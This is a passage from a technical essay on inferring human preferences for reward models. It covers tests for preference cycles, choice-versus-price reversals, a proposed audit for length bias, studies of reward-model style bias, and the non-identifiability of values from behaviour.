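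The test is weaker when comparisons are spread unevenly across pairs. In another simulation, most pairs had only a few comparisons, and the full test found a cycle 11% of the time. Restricting it to pairs with at least ten comparisons raised this to 68%. If each pair has only one comparison, an analyst can't tell a cycle from noise without further information, such as the size of the noise or which items are suspect. With half of all possible pairs compared once and six suspect items known in advance, the test succeeded 42–55% of the time.

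*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) fits the rewards to half of the comparisons and measures the misfit on the other half, so the model isn't tested on the answers that trained it. The method also subtracts the misfit that chance would produce. Suppose the model predicts that A beats B 50% of the time, and A wins 7 of 10 new comparisons. The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, but sampling noise accounts for about 0.023 of this, which leaves 0.017 as the estimate of real misfit. This correction needs at least two new comparisons of the pair. The total misfit counts as suspicious if it exceeds the level that only 5% of data sets simulated from the model exceed.

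Larger data sets can reveal smaller deviations. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that when all pairs are compared, the smallest detectable average deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items and k the number of comparisons per pair. Quadrupling n or k halves it. Because the deviation is averaged over all pairs, a few cycles among many items can still go unnoticed.

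When Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of American professional basketball, it rejected a single score per team in all nine, with a p-value below 0.001 in eight. But the teams that formed cycles changed a lot between seasons. A team that was in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. A test can therefore show that one score per item is not enough, even if it doesn't identify a lasting cause.

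For reward models, a rejection has several possible explanations besides biased raters, such as differences in taste, noise that doesn't follow a logistic curve, or an order effect missing from the model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) adds that the model's internal representation may be too coarse to distinguish responses that people tell apart. This problem is separate from cycles, which remain even with a perfect representation.

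### From bets to responses

The lottery tests need two response modes, and adapting them to chatbots takes some work. The simplest test, which counts reversals in both directions, applies to chatbots with long responses in place of $-bets. As with lotteries, unequal noise can skew the count.

Bansal and colleagues report enough detail about the human answers to show how much data this test would have. Of the 500 pairs, 71 (14.2%) were strict reversals, in which people rated one response higher but chose the other. If random error made reversals equally likely to favour the longer or the shorter response, a split of 44 to 27 or more uneven would be statistically significant. The published table sorts the reversals only by whether the response was labelled 1 or 2, which gives an unremarkable split of 39 to 32.

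The GPT-3.5 data from the same study would support a much finer test. Of its 42,000 comparisons, 8.9%, or about 3,700, were strict reversals. A split of 52% to 48% among these would be detectable, although it would reveal a bias in GPT-3.5, not in people. Bansal and colleagues also found that responses with inconsistent feedback were closer in perceived quality than those with consistent feedback. Both noise and a small bias would produce this pattern, since either can reverse a close comparison more easily than a clear one.

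The rule that choices and valuations must fall on the same side of one half is harder to apply to a learned reward model, because it needs many raters for each pair of options. Four raters choosing at random will all agree one time in eight. Pooling hundreds of different pairs doesn't solve this, because it mixes small and large differences in quality, just as a group of people can mix weak and strong tastes.

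The probit regression that O'Donoghue and colleagues used adapts best to a learned reward model. It relates each choice to the size of the person's stated preference and checks whether a constant shift remains after accounting for that size. A reward model can supply the size of the preference for each pair, so the pairs can all be different.

### A protocol for comparing response modes

An audit along these lines would have five steps.

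1. **Repeat some items.** Raters see some of the same responses again in a later session, which measures how much their answers vary by chance.
2. **Ask the same people in both modes.** They rate and compare the same responses in separate sessions, and half of them start with each mode.
3. **Fit the reward to one mode and predict the other.** For example, train a model on the ratings and use it to predict the comparisons. Hold back some ratings as a control.
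4. **Relate the errors to features of the responses.** The researchers choose these features in advance, such as length or agreement with the user.
5. **Allow the second mode its own noise level.** Only a gap that remains after this counts as evidence of bias.

Repeating items and asking people in both modes are long-standing practices. The last three steps are a proposed extension of the lottery regression to reward models.

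Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, recommend repetition as a way to monitor annotators. They calculate that comparing an annotator's labels with an expert's would take 100 to 500 items per person on three common data sets, because many of the responses are nearly equally good. Giving the annotator the same items twice needs no expert. In their model, the probability of the same answer twice is

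1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of items the annotator treats carefully and δ allows for inconsistency even on those. Someone who is careful 80% of the time, with a δ of 0.1, gives the same answer 86% of the time. However, a rater who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score, so the audit also needs the second response mode.

Steps 4 and 5 work best as a single regression. The analyst arranges each pair so that the longer response comes first in the formula and then fits

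log-odds of choosing the longer response = β × (predicted reward gap) + γ × (difference in length)

If the choices differ from the ratings only in noise, β changes and γ is zero. If γ is positive, choices favour long responses more than the ratings do.

In a simulated study of 800 pairs of responses, the difference in length is the same in every pair and is counted as 1. In 200 pairs, a model trained on ratings scores the longer response higher by 1, and in the other 600 it scores the shorter one higher by 1. With β = 1, the model predicts that people will choose the longer response 73% of the time in the first group and 27% in the second. The table shows two ways the real choices might differ from these predictions.

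| | Longer response ahead in ratings (200 pairs) | Shorter response ahead in ratings (600 pairs) | Average residual towards the longer response | Fitted β | Fitted γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | 73% | 27% | – | 1 | 0 |
| Choices are noisier | 62% | 38% | +5.4 points | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choices favour length | 78% | 32% | +5.0 points | 1 | 0.25 |

An auditor who looked only at the average residual would report a bias of about 5 points in both cases, even though there is none in the first. Noise moves both percentages towards 50%, and the shorter response is ahead in most pairs, so the longer one gains more often than it loses. The regression distinguishes the two cases because extra noise moves the groups in opposite directions, while a bias towards length moves them in the same direction.

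The predicted gaps also contain errors, which can create a false γ. If a fifth of the variation in the predicted gaps is error, the fitted β drops to roughly 0.8. In this study the shorter response leads by 0.5 on average, so the regression would compensate with a γ of about −0.1, wrongly indicating a penalty on length. The analyst can use repeated ratings to estimate the size of the errors and correct for them.

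The ratings held back in step 3 guard against a different mistake, which is to confuse a ratings-trained model's poor judgment of long responses with a difference between response modes. If the model judges long responses poorly, its errors will also vary with length when it predicts the held-back ratings. A difference between response modes should appear only in the comparisons.

### How many comparisons does it take?

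The usual formula for the sample size needed to detect a shift from 50% to 55%, at the 5% significance level and with 80% power, is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]²

This comes to about 780, or 800 in round numbers. A shift of 2 points would take about 4,900 comparisons.

The regression needs somewhat more pairs because it also has to estimate β. In the simulated study, it would detect the γ of 0.25 about 74% of the time, and it would need 920 pairs to reach 80%. Power is reduced partly because the pairs are split unevenly between the two groups. If the ratings favoured the longer response in half of the pairs, 800 pairs would give a power of 87%. Researchers can get an even split by selecting pairs after they have collected the ratings.

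These figures assume independent answers, but answers from the same person usually resemble each other. If each person judges 20 pairs and the correlation between their answers is 0.05, the required number of comparisons almost doubles, from 920 to about 1,800. Collecting them would take 90 people, each comparing 20 pairs and rating 40 responses, or 5,400 answers before any repetitions. Developers already use much larger data sets for training.

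Testing more features also produces more false alarms. Someone who tests 20 features at the 5% level should expect one even if there is no bias, so researchers need either a short list or a stricter threshold.

### What existing audits can detect

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, audited reward models with one response mode. They used hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic data set of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, and an OpenAssistant reward model before and after training on this data. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for 19 features. Developers wanted to reward two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were features a model might learn to reward by accident.

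They then regressed the reward on the features, with a separate baseline for each prompt. After training, a harmless dialogue scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with otherwise identical features, whereas before training it had scored 0.85 lower. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Because this regression uses the reward itself and not the residuals, it can reveal a preference that the model has fully learned, but not whether that preference is a mistake. The coefficient of 0.81 would be the same whether raters valued eloquence for good reasons or were distracted by it from the content.

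The trained model scored the rejected dialogue higher in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. If raters pick the response they truly value more 74% of the time, a perfect reward model will disagree with 26% of their labels. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference data sets, so noise alone could explain much of the 26%. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments are consistent with this explanation. It found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the human label in 86% of pairs where both versions of the reward model also agreed with it, but in only 34% of pairs where neither did. The human labels may be wrong in many of the latter pairs, or the three models may share a bias.

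In a more direct test, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style with the same meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When rewriting made the preferred response less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model switched to favoring the response people had rejected rose by 13%. This shows that tone affects the reward, but no human judged the rewritten versions, and people's preferences might have changed too.

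In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trace biases back to the training data. They cite earlier findings that the longer response is preferred in 56–63% of pairs in public data sets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. The imbalance alone doesn't prove a bias, since longer responses may often be better. To separate style from substance, they use RM-Bench, a test with known right answers and with each response written in a short, a detailed and a richly formatted version. The more elaborate style belongs to the right answer on Easy questions and to the wrong answer on Hard ones.

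The researchers trained a reward model, based on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, on the public Skywork data set. For each training pair, they estimated how much a slight increase in its weight would change the model's errors on each part of RM-Bench. They then calculated weights that should make the model worse on Easy questions and better on Hard ones, and trained it again with those weights. A second version set separate targets for subjects such as code and safety.

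| Weights of the training pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Adjusted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Adjusted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The original model scored below chance on Hard questions, so style often outweighed correctness. With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the model lost about as much on Easy questions as it gained on Hard ones. RM-Bench was also used to define the targets, so a separate benchmark is a useful check. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell slightly with three targets and by 4.3 points with fifteen.

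Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could also trace side effects to the training data. The first version did much worse on safety prompts that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse. They traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it with a further experiment. The weights also reduced bias in smaller and larger Gemma models without being recalculated, and partly worked for a Llama model, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the data and not just a quirk of one network.

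In this method, the benchmark's right answers replace the protocol's second response mode. Like a second mode, they provide a standard that doesn't come from the raters' comparisons, but they also let an auditor tell which side of a disagreement is wrong. They exist only where someone can write a pair with a known answer. For matters of taste, such as how much sympathy a reply should express, an auditor would still need to compare people's responses in different modes.

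### What the data sets lack

Preference data usually record a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but not which response came first, who judged the pair or when. They also contain no loops of comparisons (A with B, B with C, C with A) to test for cycles, and usually no ratings from the same people. Recording the order, an anonymous code for the annotator and the time of each answer would take very little effort. Repeated items, third responses and ratings all require extra work from annotators.

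Some data sets contain both ratings and comparisons, but the full test also needs separate sessions for the two, which HelpSteer2 did not have.

Bansal and colleagues come closer, since they collected the two kinds of answer independently, but they trained their reward models on GPT-3.5's answers because the roughly 6,000 human annotations were too few. They also did not check whether a model trained on one kind of answer made errors that varied with length or some other feature when it predicted the other kind. Their data are public, so other researchers could begin with the GPT-3.5 answers. Human raters gave both kinds of answer for 500 pairs, fewer than the 920 that the simulated study would need even if every answer were independent.

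## Can the data show which response mode is the biased one?

Comparing response modes can show how far people's prices or ratings depart from their choices. But different combinations of values and biases can produce the same answers, so the comparison can't show which answers depart from what people really want.

### The same answers from different values

Take the earlier $-bet, a 19% chance of $23.50. Suppose one person answers so many questions about it that the noise averages out. Their choices between the bet and sure sums imply that it is worth $3.94 to them, and their prices average $4.94. Writing v for the true value and b for the bias of each mode:

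v + b(choice) = $3.94

v + b(price) = $4.94

There are two equations and three unknowns. If we add any amount c to the true value and subtract it from both biases, the answers stay the same:

(v + c) + [b(m) − c] = v + b(m)

| True value of the $-bet | Bias in choices | Bias in prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3.94 | 0 | +$1.00 |
| $4.44 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| $4.94 | −$1.00 | 0 |
| $10.00 | −$6.06 | −$5.06 |

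The data determine only the difference between the biases, which is $1.00 in every row. They don't determine which bet is better, because c can differ between options. If the P-bet comes out at $4.44 in both modes and has no bias, it is better than the $-bet in the first row and worse in the third. Direct choices between the bets don't help, because their log-odds depend on the same sums of value and bias.

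A third response mode adds one equation for each option, but also one unknown bias. Even if its responses agree with the choices, both may share the same error, as Collins and James suggested.

Bayesian learners have the same problem. If a learner's prior makes the first row three times as likely as the third, its posterior will too, even after a million answers, because each answer is equally probable under both rows. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, compares this with general relativity and a rival theory that makes identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory. But a program that advises this person whether to buy the bet for $4.50 needs the correct row, because the purchase is a mistake in the first row and a bargain in the third.

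### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They assume that the learner is given what a person would do in every possible situation. The learner then has to infer a reward and a "planner" that together produce this behaviour. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's biases.

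"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that any reward function is compatible with any observed behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with a planner (a mapping from reward functions to behaviour) that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Observing the person in more situations can't rule out such a planner.

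Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it down. They describe three explanations that are absurd but short:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
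- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly irrational.

No explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour. Each of the three absurd explanations needs only a few more lines of code than the behaviour, so all three are nearly as simple as an explanation can be.

Even a learner that could exclude these three might still infer the opposite of what the person wants. If the correct explanation is changed so that the reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it again before acting, the behaviour is identical and the program is hardly longer. Similarly, for the $-bet, "choices are right and prices are $1.00 too high" is about as simple as "prices are right and choices are $1.00 too low".

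Two of the argument's three premises are that a planner can be any function and that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that it can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few symbols. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

The third premise is that a sensible account of a person's values and biases contains much more information than their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and support it informally. For example, such an account must specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. If the conjecture is false, the correct explanation might be as simple as the absurd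 ones, but we still couldn't identify it by its simplicity. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### What modest assumptions can do

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree on the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope a small set would be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

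How a person reaches a decision can provide further evidence. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet that Bob has made with great confidence. She may want to win money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that he will win. These two rewards are exact opposites, but an observer could distinguish them by knowing whether Alice considered the cards or Bob's manner. The observer would still need to know which of her thoughts were about the cards.

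In lottery experiments, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that choices involved in reversals took significantly longer than others, which they explain by a combination of imprecise preferences and overpricing. The longer response times support the idea that prices are biased, but only if their account of what makes a choice slow is right.

An assumption can also be useful without determining the value exactly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the "feasible set", and adding constraints can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

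Suppose choices misstate the value of either bet by at most $0.20. The P-bet is then worth between $4.24 and $4.64, and the $-bet between $3.74 and $4.14. The P-bet is better throughout the feasible set, although its lead could be anywhere from $0.10 to $0.90. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the answer with the smallest worst-case error, which here is a lead of $0.50, with an error of at most $0.40.

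If we assume instead that choices and prices could each be wrong by up to $0.75, the feasible range is $3.69 to $5.19 for the P-bet and $4.19 to $4.69 for the $-bet, so either bet could be better. The assumption about choices settles the ranking because it is strict enough, but no amount of data on prices and choices can confirm that assumption.

### Three views of the true value

Researchers disagree about what the true value is, and therefore about what it would mean for an inferred reward to be biased.

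Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, call a single choice between two options the "gold standard" because economists define a preference as a relation between two options. In their experiment with 571 online workers, most participants chose between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4. When people made this choice separately, 23% took the lottery, compared with 45% when it was one line in a list of 26 choices. If we treat each group as one noisy person with a β of 1, a learner trained on the lists would place the lottery about 1.0 higher, relative to the sure $3, than a learner trained on separate choices. If separate choices are the gold standard, this whole difference is a bias in the lists.

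People who choose differently in a list than in a separate choice may not be making a mistake. The experimenters paid for one randomly selected line, so someone who took the sure $3 on one line and a lottery on another could receive nothing. Freeman and colleagues suggest that this makes the "sure" $3 less attractive to people who particularly value certainty. When both options were risky, the list had no statistically significant effect (38% took the riskier option, compared with 30% in separate choices). If this explanation is right, the error is to interpret an answer from the list as if the person had faced only that line.

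Separate choices also have weaknesses. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* reports that context changes people's choices more than the prices they state. The proposed reason is that naming a price makes people think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost. Other economists prefer valuations because noise can distort a comparison between two sets of choices. The definition of a preference doesn't settle whether choices or valuations are more accurate.

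O'Donoghue and colleagues start from a second view, that choices and valuations are both noisy readings of one stable value. Under this hypothesis neither mode is biased, and any error in the inferred reward comes from too little data or a wrong model of the noise. Even if the data rejected this hypothesis, we still couldn't tell how much of the gap between the two modes to attribute to each.

Shubatt and Yang also assume a stable value, but in their model noisy thinking biases the prices people give. The model does identify which mode is wrong, because they assume that people choose the better option more than half the time. That assumption makes choices the standard for rankings, and the evidence for the model's other predictions doesn't independently confirm it.

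O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute a third view to much of the literature on preference reversals, including Tversky and Thaler (1990) and Slovic (1995). On this view, people have no stable preference and construct one in response to each question. There is then no true value against which either response mode could be biased. An inferred reward can still be wrong for a particular purpose, for example if a developer learns it from prices and uses it to predict choices.

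Suppose a learner gives equal weight to this person's choices and prices and infers that the $-bet is worth $4.44.

| View | True value of the $-bet | Error in the inferred $4.44 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices are the standard | $3.94 | $0.50 too high |
| Both modes are noisy readings of one value | About $4.44, if both are equally noisy | Only chance error |
| The question constructs the preference | None | $0.50 too high for predicting choices, $0.50 too low for predicting prices |

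With unlimited data, the second view fails in this example because chance can't explain the remaining gap of $1.00. The other two views fit the answers equally well.

### When the value is a range

People may also have a stable preference that is too vague to express as a single number. If someone considers any sum from $3.50 to $5.00 a fair price for the $-bet, $3.94 and $4.94 are both acceptable answers and neither mode is biased.

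Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, measured such ranges in 175 students in China. The P-bet was a 70% chance of ¥24, and the $-bet was a 25% chance of ¥80. Students compared each bet with various sure sums. They could pay ¥0.10 to choose for themselves or let a computer pick at random for free. Someone with a clear preference should pay the fee, so the sums at which a student left the decision to the computer show where they were unsure.

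In these and similar questions about probabilities, 77.7% of students used the random option at least once. The range of uncertainty averaged ¥1.35 for the P-bet (8% of its expected value) and ¥4.74 for the $-bet (24%). A single inferred value for the $-bet is therefore more precise than many people's preferences.

Imprecise preferences explain only some of the reversals. Shi and colleagues simulated students whose choices and valuations both came from the same imprecise preferences. Between 10% and 25% of the simulated students reversed, depending on the details of the simulation, compared with 47.5% of the real ones. Classic reversals were at most 1.7 times as common as opposite ones in the simulations, but more than nine times as common in the experiment. When they estimated choices and valuations separately, the simulations came much closer to the experiment. Between 40% and 43% of the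 simulated students reversed, and classic reversals were about four times as common as opposite ones.

The students' valuations also fell above their own ranges more often than below them. For the $-bet, 36 students gave a valuation above the top of their range in the other task, and eight gave one below the bottom. For the P-bet, the numbers were six and four. This suggests a bias that vague preferences alone don't explain, but the range also comes from students' answers to a question, and a different procedure might move it.

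When students stated values as probabilities instead of money, opposite reversals (20%) became more common than classic ones (9%). Shi and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which task researchers should rely on, and advise them to ask for values in the setting where those values will be used. This advice is sensible if the setting is known in advance, but a reward model may have to work in many settings.

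### Learning the bias from known rewards

The tie breaks if researchers know the true value of some options. They can then measure the bias on those options and subtract it elsewhere:

bias = average answer for a known option − its known value

inferred value of a new option = average answer for the new option − bias

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested an early version of this idea with simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how they planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new tasks. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

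| What the learner had to go on | Average share of the maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assumption that people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumption that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| No known rewards, but a starting assumption that people plan almost perfectly | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor a starting assumption | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It tried to infer both the rewards and the planning from behaviour alone, and its rewards were almost worthless. Yet it predicted behaviour better than the learner with known rewards. When the researchers moved the walls of the grids, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planners' actions, compared with 62% for the other learner. A learner that accurately predicts what people will do may therefore still have inferred the wrong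 rewards.

The neural network was also an imperfect planner. When the demonstrators planned perfectly, the learner with known rewards achieved 86.9% of the maximum, while a learner given an exact formula for their planning achieved 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this loss by training a neural network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planning. The network learns from examples of behaviour with known rewards. On the grid tasks, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person.

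They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with known rewards. In one experiment, the demonstrations for picking up and placing an object showed the arm only reaching towards the goal, without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal exactly, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitated the demonstrations scored 0 or less.

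Consistent errors did less harm than noise in these tests. If every demonstration misses the goal in the same predictable way, the network can learn to infer the goal from the miss, whereas noise destroys information that no training can recover. When a learner treats bias as noise, however, bias does more harm because it remains after the noise averages out.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, their method infers the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. For example, if half of the people who price a bet at $5 value it at $4 and the other half value it at $5, the method would infer $4.50 for all of them.

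Good results can require a lot of training data. For the pick-and-place task with misleading demonstrations, the score was 0.78 with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 known reward values for each, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 values for each. A simpler reaching task needed much less data, with corresponding scores of 0.93 and 0.50.

### Does the bias carry over?

Both methods assume that people err in the same way on new tasks as on the known ones. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because people may use different mental shortcuts for different tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues don't need to know what the bias is, but their proof requires behaviour in training and in use to come from the same distribution.

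If the bias changes, the error in the corrected value is

bias on the new option − bias on the known option

Suppose prices are $1.00 too high on the known bets. If they are $2.50 too high on a new bet, subtracting $1.00 leaves them $1.50 too high, which is an improvement. If they are $0.20 too high, subtracting $1.00 leaves them $0.80 too low, which is worse than no correction. A correction helps only if the new bias has the same direction as the old one and is more than half as large.

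Learning the cause of a bias may therefore be more useful than learning its size. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the 13% pull towards the middle of the price list adds $1.00 to the price of the $-bet. If the list ran from $0 to $1,000, the same pull would add more than $60 to the price of the earlier ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000.

Known rewards are also hardest to find where the bias matters most. Collins and James could tell whether people correctly priced a "lottery" that paid $12 for certain, but pricing it doesn't involve weighing a large prize against long odds. The true value of a long shot depends on the person's attitude to risk, which is what the researchers want to learn. Developers face the same problem, because a bias measured on questions with provably correct answers may differ from the bias on matters of taste.

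### Choosing a reference mode

A developer without known rewards can still give each response mode its own bias term, but must decide which mode counts as correct. With n options and M modes, the data provide M × n averages. The model has M × n biases and n true values, so it needs n more conditions. The developer usually supplies these by setting the bias of one mode, the reference mode, to zero for every option.

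The same problem arises when the bias depends on a feature of the response, such as its length. Suppose that, on a common scale, people's comparisons imply that every extra 100 words adds 0.5 to a response's reward, while their ratings imply that it adds 0.2. The data show that the two modes differ by 0.3, but not which one is biased.

| Standard | True value of 100 words | Bias in comparisons | Bias in ratings |
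| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons are correct | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Ratings are correct | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Length should not count | 0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The last row uses a judgment about values instead of a reference mode. It implies that both modes are biased in the same direction, which comparing them could not have revealed.

Software can hide this decision. Many programs keep parameters small by penalizing their squares. If the penalty applies only to the two biases, the program sets them to +0.15 for comparisons and −0.15 for ratings, and reports a true value of 0.35. Only the penalty favors 0.35 over 0.2 or 0.5, which the data support equally well.

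The reference mode doesn't have to supply most of the data. Freeman and colleagues recommend that researchers who use choice lists also ask a control group to make a single choice each, and test the lists for bias against those answers. A developer could likewise collect mostly ratings and use a smaller set of comparisons as the reference, or the reverse. Either way, fitting the model once with each mode as the reference is worthwhile. If the same option ranks first both times, the best option doesn't depend on the reference mode. The reference mode does matter for the two bets, because the $-bet is worth $0.50 less than the P-bet if choices are correct and $0.50 more if prices are.
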